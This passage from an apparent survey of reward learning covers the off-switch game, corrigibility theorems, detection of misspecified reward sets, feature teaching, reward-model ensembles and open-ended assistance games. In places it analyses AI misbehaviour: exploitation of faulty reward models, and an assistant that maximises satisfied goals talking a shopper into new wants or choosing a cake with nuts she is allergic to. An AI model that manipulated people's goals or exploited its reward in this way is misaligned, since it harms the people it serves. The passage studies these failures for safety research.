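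Suppose her goal is A, and the robot initially gives A a probability of 20 per cent. She puts her block on the side. An ordinary IRL robot assumes that someone with goal A would always do this and someone with goal B would do it half the time, so its probability for A rises only to 33 per cent. It puts the last block on top, which completes B. If she had put her block on top, the robot would have put its own on the side and also completed B. Whenever the robot's initial probability for A is below one third, neither of her moves can lead to A.

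The proposed robot expects her to consider how a somewhat unreliable robot would interpret her move. Someone with goal B would then put her block on top, because a block there can't suggest goal A, so a block on the side signals A. If she is nearly perfectly rational, the robot becomes almost certain of A after this one move, even if it initially gave A a probability of 1 per cent. Lazarski and Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning gives an optimal pair of strategies in any game where each goal has its own signal and sending it loses no reward.

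They call the robot corrigible because she can steer it to any goal in Θ from any initial belief. This doesn't help if her goal is outside Θ. Suppose she wants all four blocks in one stack. If she puts her block on top, the robot becomes certain that she wants B and puts the last block on the side. If she puts hers on the side, the single stack is already impossible. The method therefore assumes that Θ contains the true reward. It also needs a nearly rational person whose signals the robot interprets correctly.

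*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2026) makes deference a goal in its own right. It gives the assistant a weighted sum of five utilities. In descending order of weight, they reward deferring to the person, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. The deference term is +1 if the assistant waits for approval and −1 if it acts without approval or switches itself off.

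The assistant will wait even if its candidate set excludes the true reward, because the weights are far enough apart that the task can't outweigh deference. Suppose the task's value to the person lies between −8 and +8. In the most favourable case, weights of 35, 19, 18, 17 and 1 meet Nayebi's conditions. Waiting then scores 70 more than acting on the deference term, while acting can score at most 16 more on the task term. An assistant whose only candidate for U is +4 will therefore wait even if the true value is −8.

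Waiting helps only if the person then makes a good decision. Nayebi proves that the assistant won't harm her on average, and may benefit her, if she switches it off whenever she should expect its action to be worse than shutdown, and if shutdown itself isn't harmful on average. A toddler in a self-driving car wouldn't meet the first condition. The assistant also has to ask about everything. Carey had already objected that a similar rule, under which an indifferent robot always defers, defeats the purpose of giving the robot autonomy.

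The designer must now specify the other safety goals correctly. An assistant that misjudges whether its off switch still works, or which effects are irreversible, could satisfy a faulty version of these goals. Nayebi bounds the probability that a single decision violates a safety goal. The bound is a constant times the sum of the assistant's planning error and four times its model error, which is the largest error in its overall utility function. With the weights above, the constant is 2.33, so a planning error of 0.01 and a model error of 0.005 give a bound of 7 per cent. Mistaking −8 for +4 on the task counts as a model error of 12, which pushes the bound above 100 per cent and makes it useless. Nayebi's exact theorem still guarantees that the assistant waits if it optimises correctly and the safety terms are right.

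Nayebi also gives a theorem for assistants that make many decisions, but its conditions can hold only if the discount factor γ is below 1/9, which means that a reward one step later counts for less than a ninth as much as an immediate one. The theorem requires three safety margins to exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum of the weights, with the task's weight multiplied by the largest possible task value. The bound on γ follows because one of these margins can't exceed the fourth weight, and the sum is more than four times that weight. Most assistants that plan ahead would need a much higher γ, so the theorem doesn't cover them.

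## Detecting that no candidate reward fits

When every candidate reward favours the robot's plan, the robot treats the person's objections as mistakes. But a person who seems to make mistakes constantly may want something that the candidates leave out. To detect this, the robot in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) estimates how well any of the candidates explains what the person does, in addition to comparing them with one another as ordinary Bayesian inference does. In 2020, Bobu and colleagues extended the method from physical corrections to full demonstrations.

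### Estimating β along with the reward

Most methods fix β, the number that expresses how reliably the person chooses what is best for her. Bobu and colleagues let the robot infer it. After each human input u, the robot updates a joint probability for every pair of θ and β:

P(θ, β | u) ∝ P(u | θ, β) × P(θ, β)

If the true reward is among the candidates, the human's behaviour should look nearly optimal under at least one θ, and the robot will infer a high β for that θ. If the true reward is missing, her behaviour may look erratic under every θ, and the robot will infer a low β for each one. The robot raises an alarm if the most probable β is below some threshold for every candidate.

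This test requires θ to have a fixed length. Otherwise, the robot could account for erratic behaviour by shrinking the weights instead of lowering β. The scale of β still depends on the features, so Bobu and colleagues suggest setting the threshold with a few simulated paths for each task.

They describe three ways to respond to a low β:

- The robot can stop and ask what the person means, which suits tasks that the two do together.
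- It can ignore the input and carry on.
- It can give the input less weight when it updates its estimate or plans its next movement.

Joint inference reduces the input's weight automatically, because the closer β is to 0, the less the input changes the probabilities of the rewards. For learned rewards in general, *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) similarly aims to weaken updates wherever the reward is likely to be wrong.

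Ignoring the input is the riskiest response. If a person pushes a robot's arm away from her body and the robot has no feature for her body, the push is the best evidence of what its candidate rewards lack. A robot that discards the push avoids learning something false, but it returns to the path she was trying to change.

### Judging a single push

Joint inference over many candidates is too slow for a robot that must respond almost at once when a person pushes it. Bobu and colleagues therefore estimate β from the efficiency of the push. The robot works out how the push would change its path, and how the new path would change the features it knows about, such as the distance to the table. It then calculates the smallest push that would have changed those features by the same amount. If the actual push was much larger, the person probably wanted to change something other than those features.

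With u for the actual push and u* for the smallest equivalent one, the estimate is

β = k / (2λ(|u|² − |u*|²))

Here k is the number of dimensions in which she can push (seven for an arm with seven joints), and λ is how much she minds the effort. The less effort she wasted on the known features, the higher the estimate.

Suppose that only the downward part of a push changes the distance to the table, and that λ is 1. A push with a downward part of 3 units and a sideways part of 1 has |u|² = 10 and |u*|² = 9, so β is 7/2 = 3.5. If the sideways part is 4 units instead, |u|² is 25 and β falls to 7/32, or about 0.22. The person making the second push was probably trying to correct something other than the distance to the table.

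Bobu and colleagues determined what counts as a low β by asking 12 people to correct a particular feature and computing β with and without that feature in the robot's list. The estimates were significantly higher when the list included the feature. The robot can use these data to convert any new estimate into a probability that the push concerned a listed feature, and it multiplies its usual change to the weights by roughly that probability. This calibration also makes the exact value of λ unimportant, as long as the robot uses the same value throughout.

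The method judges each push separately, which can mislead the robot. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021) describes a robot that carries a bag of groceries with two arms. A person pushes one arm away from an obstacle, which brings the arms closer together, and she means to correct the other arm next. Taken alone, the first push suggests that she wants the robot to squeeze the bag. Li and colleagues had the robot interpret the whole sequence of pushes, and it did better in their user studies than robots that treated each push separately or looked only at the final path. Their method still assumes that the robot has the right features.

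### Early demonstrations with people

Bobu and colleagues first tested joint inference on demonstrations. Twelve people guided the arm as it carried the cup past the laptop to the table. The robot considered 19 weightings of its three features and nine values of β from 0.01 to 100.

When the task was to keep the cup away from the laptop, which was a known feature, 10 of the 12 demonstrations led the robot to the correct weighting with a high β. The other two passed too close to the laptop. With all 12 combined, the robot still found the correct weighting, but the most probable β was about 1, compared with 100 for one of the best single demonstrations.

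When the demonstrators kept the cup away from their own bodies, which was not one of the robot's features, the robot put its probability on the lowest values of β and spread it almost evenly over the weightings. This distribution correctly indicated that the robot couldn't explain the demonstrations.

The method failed when the researchers changed the starting position so that some paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop. The robot inferred with high confidence from such a path that the person wanted the cup kept away from the laptop. Other participants' paths avoided their bodies but passed close to the laptop, and these produced a low β. When all 12 demonstrations were combined, the robot still slightly favored the laptop explanation, but with much less confidence.

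The opposite error also occurred when participants tried to keep the cup close to the table. The robot's model included this feature, but the demonstrations looked erratic because the robot added up the distance to the table along the whole path. The best path by that measure dropped to the table immediately and stayed there, whereas most people lowered the cup gradually. The robot could not clearly identify the right weighting from one such demonstration, though it could from all 12. A low β can therefore mean that the designer defined a feature differently from how people think of it.

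A separate user study tested learning from pushes that people gave while the robot worked. In a 2 by 2 design, another 12 people used two versions of the robot, one with a fixed β and one that estimated it, and corrected either a feature that was in the robot's model or one that wasn't. In some tasks the robot carried the cup too high, and in others it held the cup at the wrong angle. Bobu and colleagues measured regret as the difference in features between the robot's path and the path they had asked people to teach.

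| Measure | Result for the robot that estimated β |
| --- | --- |
| regret, feature unknown to the robot | lower (p = 0.001) |
| regret, feature known to the robot | no significant difference (p = 0.9991) |
| participants' reports of unintended learning | less (p = 0.0046) |
| participants' ratings of task completion | no significant difference (p = 0.348) |
| participants' ratings of the robot's understanding | no significant difference (p = 0.46) |

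(The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two versions were really the same.)

The ratings fit what the method can do, which is to make fewer new mistakes without correcting the original one. If someone tilts the cup upright and the robots' reward models include only distance to the table, the fixed-β robot wrongly changes how high it carries the cup. The other robot mostly leaves the height alone, but it doesn't learn to hold the cup upright either.

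These are early demonstrations. Bobu and colleagues had predicted that the two methods would be equally good for the known features, but twelve people are too few to establish that. The researchers also chose what each participant should want and calibrated the robot on pushes whose purpose they knew, advantages a household robot would not have.

### The three-path example with β left free

The correlated demonstrations resemble the earlier three-path example, in which a person who cared only about her body led the robot to infer that she wanted to avoid the laptop. She took path A 6.3 per cent of the time and paths B and C 46.8 per cent each, and the robot assumed the correct β of 2. The robot could instead fit β separately for each candidate reward.

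"Avoid the laptop" gives a reward of 1 to path B and 0 to the others, so it predicts B with probability e^β / (e^β + 2). This matches the actual 0.468 when β is 0.57. "Stay near the laptop" would fit best with a negative β, which would mean she tends to choose what she likes least. Since β can't be negative, the best fit is at β = 0, which gives each path a probability of one third.

| | β fixed at 2 | β fitted to each candidate |
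| --- | --- | --- |
| divergence of "avoid the laptop" (nats) | 0.418 | 0.174 |
| divergence of "stay near the laptop" (nats) | 0.810 | 0.213 |
| average gain in log odds per observation | 0.392 | 0.039 |
| typical odds after 20 observations | 2,500 to 1 | 2.2 to 1 |
| typical odds after 200 observations | 10³⁴ to 1 | 2,400 to 1 |

Leaving β free makes the robot about ten times slower to reach the same false confidence. The delay is useful if someone checks on the robot in the meantime. But after a few hundred observations, the robot is nearly certain that she wants to avoid the laptop, and in a new scene it will still carry the cup past her body to avoid it.

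With a β of 0.57, the robot would raise an alarm if the threshold were 1, but not if it were 0.5. No threshold on β can separate this person from an erratic one who really wants to avoid the laptop and has a β of 0.57, because both take path B equally often.

Bobu and colleagues also acknowledge that a low β doesn't show whether the candidate rewards or the human model is wrong. The person who put off writing her paper until the last day looked erratic to a robot whose human model ignored procrastination, even though her reward was among its candidates.

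### Checking predictions in more detail

The erratic person takes paths A and C equally often, while the person who cares about her body takes C more than seven times as often as A. A *posterior predictive check* can find such patterns. The statistician uses the fitted model to simulate new data, then compares a feature of the simulated data with the same feature of the real data.

Suppose that, out of 20 choices, the person takes B nine times, C ten times and A once. Both laptop candidates predict that A and C are equally likely at every value of β. If they were, the chance of her taking A at most once in the 11 times she took either A or C would be only 0.6 per cent. The robot can therefore conclude that something is wrong with both candidates, even without a feature for her body. More generally, under the Boltzmann-rational model, a person should choose options with the same features equally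 often. Real paths rarely have exactly the same features, though, so a designer would need to decide which ones are close enough to compare.

The result depends on what the designer compares. In this example, the check would find nothing if it compared the overall likelihood of the real data with that of the simulated data, which is a natural choice. The model gives A and C the same probability, so the likelihood depends only on how often she takes B, and the robot has already chosen β to match that frequency.

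Le (2026), in *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?*, proves that a likelihood-based check can fail in a similar way. Zafar and Nicholls had proposed using such a check to choose the learning rate, which sets how strongly a model learns from data that it may not fit. Le shows that in linear regression with normally distributed noise of unknown size and a standard uninformative prior, the result of the check doesn't depend on the data. In simulations, the check always picked the lowest learning rate available, and the model's 90 per cent prediction intervals were 1.5 to 1.9 times as wide as those from better methods. The exact result doesn't hold under informative priors, and Le presents it as a limit on one method rather than an argument against predictive checks.

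Another approach is to test whether *any* rewards could explain a set of choices. Makur and Singh (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models*, do this for choices between pairs. In their models, each item i has a utility wᵢ, and the probability of preferring i to j is F(wᵢ − wⱼ), where F is a known function that rises from 0 to 1. With one common choice of F, this is the Boltzmann-rational model for two options. (*Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (2024) develops a test for that case alone.)

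Makur and Singh fit the utilities to the data and measure how far the predicted probabilities are from the real ones. Suppose a person picks tea over coffee, coffee over juice, and juice over tea, each two thirds of the time. The best-fitting utilities are all equal, so the model predicts one half for every pair and is off by 17 percentage points on each. When people compare every pair of n items k times, the smallest gap between the predicted and real probabilities that any test can reliably detect is proportional to 1/√(nk). Halving that gap therefore takes four times as many comparisons per pair.

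This test gives every item its own utility, so it doesn't assume that the designer has listed the right features. Combined with a test of the features, it could help distinguish a wrong candidate set from a wrong human model. If no utilities fit, the human model is probably wrong, though the person's tastes may instead depend on something about the comparison, such as the order of the options. If separate utilities for each item fit well but weighted sums of the known features don't, a feature is probably missing.

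The separation is incomplete, because the woman who ate cake on four evenings out of five behaved exactly like someone with a reward of 1.39 for eating it. Her choices would pass both tests even though they came from temptation. Makur and Singh also point out that nobody can tell from the observed comparisons whether the unobserved ones would fit. An assistant faces the same limit whenever it enters a new kind of situation.

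### Learning more slowly

A robot that can't tell whether its candidates are wrong could learn more slowly from everything. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, reviews *tempered* updating, which raises the likelihood to a power w, called the learning rate:

P(θ | data) ∝ P(θ) × P(data | θ)^w

With w below 1, each observation counts for less and the posterior stays more spread out. Choosing w is difficult, and Jewson lists several competing methods.

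*SafeBayes*, which Peter Grünwald introduced, chooses the learning rate from the data. In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) studied a regression problem in which some measurements were noisier than others, but the model assumed equal noise. With more data, ordinary Bayesian inference put its probability on increasingly complicated models. SafeBayes tends to pick a low learning rate when the ordinary posterior fails to settle in this way, and it gave encouraging results.

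An assistant with a missing feature may have the opposite problem. In the three-path example, the posterior settles quickly on the wrong reward. Tempering multiplies the gain in log odds by w, so with β fixed at 2 and w = 0.1, the gain is 0.039 per observation instead of 0.392. Tempering therefore causes the same delay as leaving β free, and the robot still settles on the same wrong reward. *Asymptotics of Gibbs Posterior Measures on Infinite-Dimensional Hypothesis Spaces* (2026) shows that, in general, tempered and ordinary posteriors concentrate on the same members of a misspecified set if they concentrate at all.

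Jewson notes that a single learning rate w generally can't correct the uncertainty about every parameter at once. For example, a robot may have good evidence of how much a person minds effort but misleading evidence about the laptop. Bobu and colleagues estimate β separately for each feature when they interpret pushes, so the robot can learn about one feature from a push without learning about another.

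Jewson also describes methods that replace the likelihood with another measure of how badly a candidate fits. These methods can change which candidate the posterior favours. For an assistance robot, the ideal measure would be the harm to the person if the robot acted on that candidate, but calculating this requires knowing her true reward.

### Adding a "none of these" hypothesis

The designer could add a hypothesis that none of the candidate rewards is right, and let Bayes' rule raise its probability when the candidates predict badly. To do this, she has to specify how a person would behave if the hypothesis were true. That is hard because the person could then have almost any other reward, whereas a candidate such as "avoid the laptop" predicts particular choices.

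Bobu and colleagues include such a hypothesis in their method for pushes. It says that if a push has nothing to do with the known features, the resulting changes in those features follow a normal distribution centred on no change, with a width chosen by the designer. An extremely wide distribution gives every particular change a tiny probability, while an extremely narrow one practically rules out any noticeable change. Bobu and colleagues report that the robot never detects a misspecified candidate set at either extreme.

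The three-path example shows how much the choice matters. If "none of these" means that the person picks each path a third of the time, it beats "avoid the laptop" by 0.205 nats per observation when β is fixed at 2, but loses by 0.039 when β is free. A more flexible version would learn how often she takes each path from her successive choices, favoring no frequencies at the start. After the 20 choices above, it leads "avoid the laptop" by between 4 and 5 to 1, even with the best β for the laptop candidate, and its lead keeps growing with more choices.

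Learning the frequencies works here because she repeatedly chooses among the same three paths. But an arm can move a cup in countless ways. If the robot distinguishes 1,500 paths and sees 20 different ones, the flexible hypothesis predicts little better than chance, and almost any candidate that is partly right will predict better.

Seshadri and Ugander (2020), in *Fundamental Limits of Testing the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives in Discrete Choice*, prove how many observations it can take to test a model against a catch-all alternative. They study the Boltzmann-rational model with a free utility for each option, in which adding juice to a menu doesn't change how often someone picks tea relative to coffee. Choices can violate this condition in far more ways than they can satisfy it. Any test meant to detect every violation needs a number of observations at least proportional to √d,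 where d is the sum of the sizes of all the menus. If every possible menu is used, √d is about 71 for 10 drinks and about 127,000 for 30. If only pairs are used, it is about 29 for 30 drinks.

So a designer who tests for particular kinds of violation needs far less data. Instead of the hypothesis "something else", she might add the hypothesis that the person cares about some unlisted object close to one of the paths. This hypothesis makes definite predictions, but the designer has to think of it first.

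The designer must also decide what the robot should do when "none of these" becomes probable, because that hypothesis doesn't include a reward. In the off-switch game, the robot that considered only a value of +4 had no reason to defer. Suppose the designer adds "none of these" and tells the robot to value its action at −8 if that hypothesis is true. The robot then defers to a person who errs 10 per cent of the time once the probability of "none of these" exceeds about 5 per cent. It does so only because the designer has in effect added −8 to the candidate set.

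### Why larger candidate sets hide the fault

Adding candidates makes it more likely that the true reward is in the set, but harder to notice when it isn't. In the three-path example, suppose a kettle stands beside path A and nowhere else, and the designer adds distance from the kettle as a fourth feature. The candidate "avoid the kettle" gives path A a reward of 0 and the other two a reward of 1, just as the person's true reward does. The robot could have detected that no candidate fit when it had only three features, but now it finds a perfect fit with β = 2, and every check passes. In a new scene without a kettle, it has no reason to keep the cup away from the person's body.

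An extra feature that is correlated with a missing one can hide the omission. Milli and colleagues' advice to include too many features rather than too few therefore has a disadvantage, which their simulations couldn't show because their features were independent.

The same trade-off applies to assumptions about how people choose. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020) orders models of pairwise choice by generality. The strictest derive every probability from utilities, more general ones require only some consistency between pairs, and the most general allows any probabilities. Suppose someone picks A over B 60 per cent of the time, B over C 60 per cent, and A over C only 51 per cent. No Boltzmann utilities fit these figures, because they would require the person to pick A over C more often than A over B. The figures do fit a model that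 requires only that A be picked over C more than half the time. The most general model fits any figures, so no data could show that it was wrong.

In a rich set of candidate rewards, some candidate can explain almost any single input, so the robot needs many varied inputs before all the wrong candidates fail. Bobu and colleagues call this the fundamental problem with detection. They tested their method on only three features and don't know how it would perform with more.

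Neural networks make the problem worse because they can represent so many different rewards. The method in *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (2025) can use a neural network, but it assumes that the person's reward is in the hypothesis space. It treats conflicting preferences as false, for instance because the person made a mistake or someone tampered with the data. This makes learning more reliable if the assumption holds, but otherwise the method may discard the answers that would have shown that the reward was missing.

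A good fit in training is also weak evidence about what happens when a system optimises the reward. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) models a learned reward as a mixture of what people find acceptable and a spurious feature that they happened to favour in the training data. Optimising this reward pushes the system towards outputs with more of the spurious feature. In one example, the reward looks predictive in training, but optimising it lowers the proportion of outputs that people accept.

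More varied data would help, but the robot can deliberately seek useful variety only in the features it already has. For example, it can look for a scene that separates the kettle from the laptop, because it measures both. It doesn't measure the person's body, so it will find a scene that separates the kettle from her body only by chance or with her help.

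## Enlarging the candidate set or building it during the interaction

A person can help a robot find informative scenes and can also teach it the feature it lacks. Designers can also replace the list of features with a neural network, start from an enormous set of possible goals, or have a language model write new goals during a conversation. With all these methods, the designer doesn't have to list every candidate by hand, but each method still assumes something about the true reward.

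### Teaching a missing feature

In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020) proposed that a robot that can't explain a correction should ask the person to teach it the missing feature. The same researchers extended the method in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022). If a push yields a β below a threshold, the robot asks the person for *feature traces*. In each trace, she moves the arm from a position where the feature is strong to one where it is weak. To teach closeness to the laptop, for example, she holds the robot's hand above the laptop and moves it away until she is comfortable with the distance.

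She doesn't have to put a number on any position. The robot assumes that the feature weakens steadily along each trace, and that all traces start at the same high value and end at the same low one. A neural network φ learns to give a value to every state. For a state s that comes before s′ in a trace, training pushes this quantity towards one:

e^φ(s) / (e^φ(s) + e^φ(s′))

A trace of 31 states, the average length in one experiment, contains 465 such pairs, so ten traces provide 4,650. The robot adds the new feature to its list with a weight of zero, then returns to the original push and updates the weights.

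Bobu and colleagues taught their arm several features, including closeness to a person, which the kitchen robot has lacked in most of the examples so far. With that feature, the kitchen robot could have represented what the woman wanted when it wrongly concluded that she cared about the laptop.

To test whether ordinary users could teach features, Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to move a simulated arm with a mouse. Each person gave ten traces for each of three features: distance from the table, closeness to the laptop and closeness to a person. Measured against the correct features at 10,000 arm positions, the learned features had much smaller errors than untrained networks (p < 0.0001). Their errors did not differ significantly from those of features the researchers had taught (p = 0.0964), but this doesn't establish that users teach as well as experts, and all 12 participants had a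 technical background.

Another experiment used a physical robot arm that started with two features and had to learn a third. For comparison, a neural network learned the reward from full demonstrations, using the two starting features and the raw positions of the joints and objects. Learning the third feature first gave a more accurate reward across the positions the arm could reach, even though the network received more data. The advantage was less clear when novices taught every feature from scratch.

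*Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) reports the opposite ranking. Its method learns a reward directly from states and outperformed feature-by-feature teaching whenever any features were missing, even when people gave ten traces for each missing feature. Each team found its own method better than its version of the other approach, so the order in which a robot should learn features and rewards remains unsettled.

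Feature teaching still assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of features, and that each feature depends on something the robot measures. Bobu and colleagues' robot recorded positions and orientations, so nobody could have taught it to avoid noise. Its features also ignored history, so they couldn't represent a preference for one coffee and one tea a day. Feature teaching also assumes that the person knows what she was trying to correct. Bobu and colleagues consider this fair because she has just intervened, but someone can dislike how an arm moves without knowing why.

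Recent methods look for features that demonstrations have left unclear. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) compares several demonstrations of a task. A feature that the person consistently optimises varies little between them, while an unclear one varies widely. A feature may also vary widely because the person doesn't care about it, so the robot has to ask. It names the unclear features and requests demonstrations that address them. These requests worked better than random ones. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) develops better questions for the same situation, but assumes "access to a candidate feature set". Neither method lets the robot ask about a feature outside its candidate set.

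### Correcting the features in words

A person who can't easily demonstrate a feature may be able to name it. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes FLEX, a system in which a language model edits a robot's features after each spoken or written correction. If someone says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", the model makes three kinds of edit:

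- It adds distance from the laptop, if no existing feature covers the complaint, and writes the program that computes it.
- It generalises the feature to other electronic devices, such as phones.
- It removes features that seem irrelevant, such as distance from a wooden bowl.

The robot then learns the weights from demonstrations. In simulated tests on a small grid, the researchers compared FLEX with three alternatives. A score of 1 means the best possible path and 0 the worst:

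| Method | Task needs a new feature | Task needs a more general feature | Task needs all three edits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| only adds features | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| starts with a long list and removes features | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| rewrites the whole list in one step | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| FLEX | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.99 |

The method that starts with a long list comes closest to Milli and colleagues' advice to include too many features. It did well when the robot only had to discard features from it, but the list didn't contain every feature at the right level of generality.

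In one study, 12 participants typed corrections for a simulated arm that carried coffee, a candle or a bowling ball. They rated FLEX as understanding their intentions better than the method that only adds features (p = 0.006) and the one that only removes them (p = 0.031). However, the researchers assigned the participants' preferences and chose ones that most people share, such as keeping coffee away from electronics.

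The researchers acknowledge that the language model's common sense "breaks down for personal or counterintuitive" preferences. Suppose the laptop is borrowed and the person doesn't mind risking her own phone. FLEX may still generalise to all electronics, and the robot will then take needless detours until demonstrations correct this. Removing a feature is riskier, because if the wooden bowl is an heirloom, the robot can no longer represent her concern for it until another correction brings the feature back.

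FLEX therefore assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of features that a language model can infer from a correction and turn into a program. It learns nothing about the weights from words, so it infers only that the laptop matters from the instruction "stay *even further* away from the laptop".

### Neural networks as candidate sets

A designer can avoid naming features by training a neural network to compute the reward from raw measurements. Chatbot developers use such networks, called *reward models*, to predict which of two answers people will prefer. The candidate set consists of every function the network can compute. Many of these functions usually fit the training data equally well, but training produces only one of them.

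Which reward function training reaches depends on the architecture, the starting weights, the training procedure and the form of the data. Together these act as a prior, although nobody wrote down any probabilities. Suppose a model has two weights, one for the cup's closeness to the laptop and one for its closeness to a lamp. If the lamp stands beside the laptop in every training scene, the cup is always equally close to both, and people's choices determine only the total effect of closeness, say −2 per unit. If both weights start at zero, training changes them equally, and each ends at −1.

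Suppose the designer records closeness to the lamp in units a third as large, which makes the recorded values three times as big. Every training step then changes the lamp's weight three times as much, and that weight multiplies the larger values, so the lamp accounts for nine times as much of the effect as the laptop, or −1.8 against −0.2. Both robots predict the training choices equally well. But in a room without a lamp, the second robot hardly avoids the laptop, purely because of the designer's choice of units.

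Tien and colleagues studied this kind of error, which they call *causal confusion*. A learned reward may depend on something that is only correlated with what people want. Such a reward can predict people's choices well and still lead to bad behaviour when a system optimises it. Bobu and colleagues had a similar problem even when the network had to learn only one feature. Training on positions and orientations together was "surprisingly difficult" because the two were correlated, so they trained each feature on one or the other.

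One response is to train several networks, called an *ensemble*, and treat their disagreement as uncertainty. A cautious system can then give each answer the lowest score it gets from any of the networks. This resembles the robot that avoided lava by planning for the worst of a sample of candidate rewards. Both methods protect the person only where the candidates differ.

In the lamp example, if all the networks start with weights close to zero, they all assign the penalty to the lamp, and the ensemble is confident but wrong. If their starting weights vary widely, they divide the penalty between the lamp and the laptop in different ways, and the cautious system avoids both objects. The ensemble's uncertainty about the laptop therefore depends on how widely the designer spreads the starting weights.

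Eisenstein and colleagues found in 2023 that reward models in an ensemble share errors, so using an ensemble makes a faulty reward harder to exploit but doesn't prevent exploitation. Suppose each of five networks overrates a harmful answer 20 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, all five overrate the same answer about three times in 10,000. If half of each network's errors come from a fault in the shared training data, all five are wrong together at least 10 per cent of the time. Adding a sixth network trained on the same data wouldn't bring that below 10 per cent.

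*Masked IRL* (2025) simulated people who cared about up to five things, including a robot's distance from their faces and the angle of a mug. A network that received the robot's path and a written instruction could still learn spurious correlations. The paper also used a language model to mark which measurements the instruction made relevant and trained the network accordingly, which worked at least as well in every comparison. The developers of FLEX argue that a robot that learns while people use it must rely on a few features, because it can't collect enough data to learn from raw observations.

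With a neural network, the designer no longer has to assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. The designer does have to assume that the network's inputs contain what the person cares about, and that training will favour a function close to the true reward wherever the system later acts. The assumption about training is harder to check than a list of features, because nobody can tell from the network's weights whether it holds.

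### Planning with 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses

A very large set is easier to handle when its members share a structure. In the Minecraft game that Laidlaw and colleagues built, a goal specifies which of ten block types, including air, belongs at each location in an 11 × 10 × 10 grid. An assistant can't store a probability for each of roughly 10⁴⁰⁰ goals, so their system, AssistanceZero, predicts the probability of each block type at each location, which takes only 11,000 numbers.

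This shortcut works because the reward is a sum over blocks. A correct move earns +1 and an incorrect one −1, so if the assistant is 70 per cent sure that a location should hold stone, placing stone there has an expected reward of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The assistant can calculate this without knowing which complete house the person has in mind.

A neural network makes these predictions from the history of the game, and also predicts the person's next action. The assistant uses both in a *tree search*, which explores possible sequences of moves:

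1. It picks a promising move of its own and samples a reply from the predicted human actions.
2. It estimates the reward by averaging over the predicted blocks.
3. It repeats this until it reaches a position it hasn't yet considered, and the network estimates the reward that would follow.
4. It uses the result to revise its estimates of the earlier moves, then starts again.

The assistant learns from simulated games, where the goal is available to correct its predictions. Laidlaw and colleagues first tried a standard learning method without a separate goal predictor. Early in training, most of that assistant's guesses were wrong and lost reward, so it learned to build almost nothing.

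In tests on new houses, a simulated person working alone took 200 building actions and completed 71 per cent of the house. With AssistanceZero, the person took 158 actions, the pair completed 80 per cent of the house, and the assistant built 27 per cent of it. With the best version of the standard method, the person still took 191 actions and the assistant built 7 per cent.

Laidlaw and colleagues then tested an assistant with 16 real players, who each built the same house repeatedly under different conditions. The players needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated its helpfulness at 3.1, compared with 4.0 for an expert human and 1.7 for an assistant that imitated human helpers. Players were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. After a player removed one or two misplaced blocks, it removed others like them.

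These results show that an assistance game can be solvable even with a huge candidate set. They don't show what happens when the true reward is missing from the set, because the researchers gave every player a blueprint of a house from their dataset and the reward always counted correct blocks. Despite its size, the set excludes the rewards of the player who wants to build the roof herself, a player who would accept either of two houses, and a player who wants the walls finished first.

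The prior comes from the dataset of houses that people built for an earlier project. The network tended to overfit to the houses it had seen most recently, so Laidlaw and colleagues penalised abrupt changes in its predictions. In a smaller test, the assistant built 25 per cent of the house with this penalty and 18 per cent without it.

Someone who wanted a giant letter A would have a goal that is in the candidate set but unlike anything in the training data. Exact Bayesian inference can recover from a low prior probability if the evidence is good. The network only approximates Bayesian inference, and it learned to do so from houses. It might therefore keep trying to turn the letter into a house long after exact inference would have assigned that goal a low probability.

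Laidlaw and colleagues suggest extending the method to chatbots. The possible goals would be a large collection of written task descriptions, and a language model would judge whether the assistant had completed the task. Someone would still have to put together the collection before training.

### Letting the set of goals grow

*Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) drops the requirement that designers list the goals beforehand. Its *Open-Universe Assistance Game* replaces the fixed θ with a set of goals that can change at every step. A shopper might start with "buy cake ingredients", refine this to "vanilla cake for 12" and later add "no dairy". The same rules determine the next state of the world and the next set of goals, and the reward is the number of current goals the assistant has satisfied.

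This reward is still restrictive because it only counts satisfied goals. One of Ma and colleagues' simulated shoppers is allergic to nuts and likes light, tangy lemon cakes that aren't too sweet. Suppose each of these is a separate goal. A lemon cake made with almonds could satisfy "light", "tangy", "lemon" and "not too sweet", for a reward of 4. A plain sponge without nuts satisfies only "no nuts", "light" and "not too sweet", for a reward of 3. The almond cake therefore gets the higher reward, even though it could make her ill.

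An assistant that maximises the count would also have a reason to influence what she wants. If it can't find a dairy-free cake, it could persuade her to want candles, napkins and paper plates, and then satisfy three more goals. The game allows her goals to change, but the reward is the same whether she developed a goal herself or the assistant talked her into it.

Ma and colleagues don't try to solve the game exactly. Their method, GOOD (short for "goals from open-ended dialogue"), uses language models to do the following:

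- propose new lists of goals after each round of conversation, including goals the person hasn't stated
- remove lists that seem irrelevant or unlikely
- rank the remaining lists
- choose an action, which may be another question

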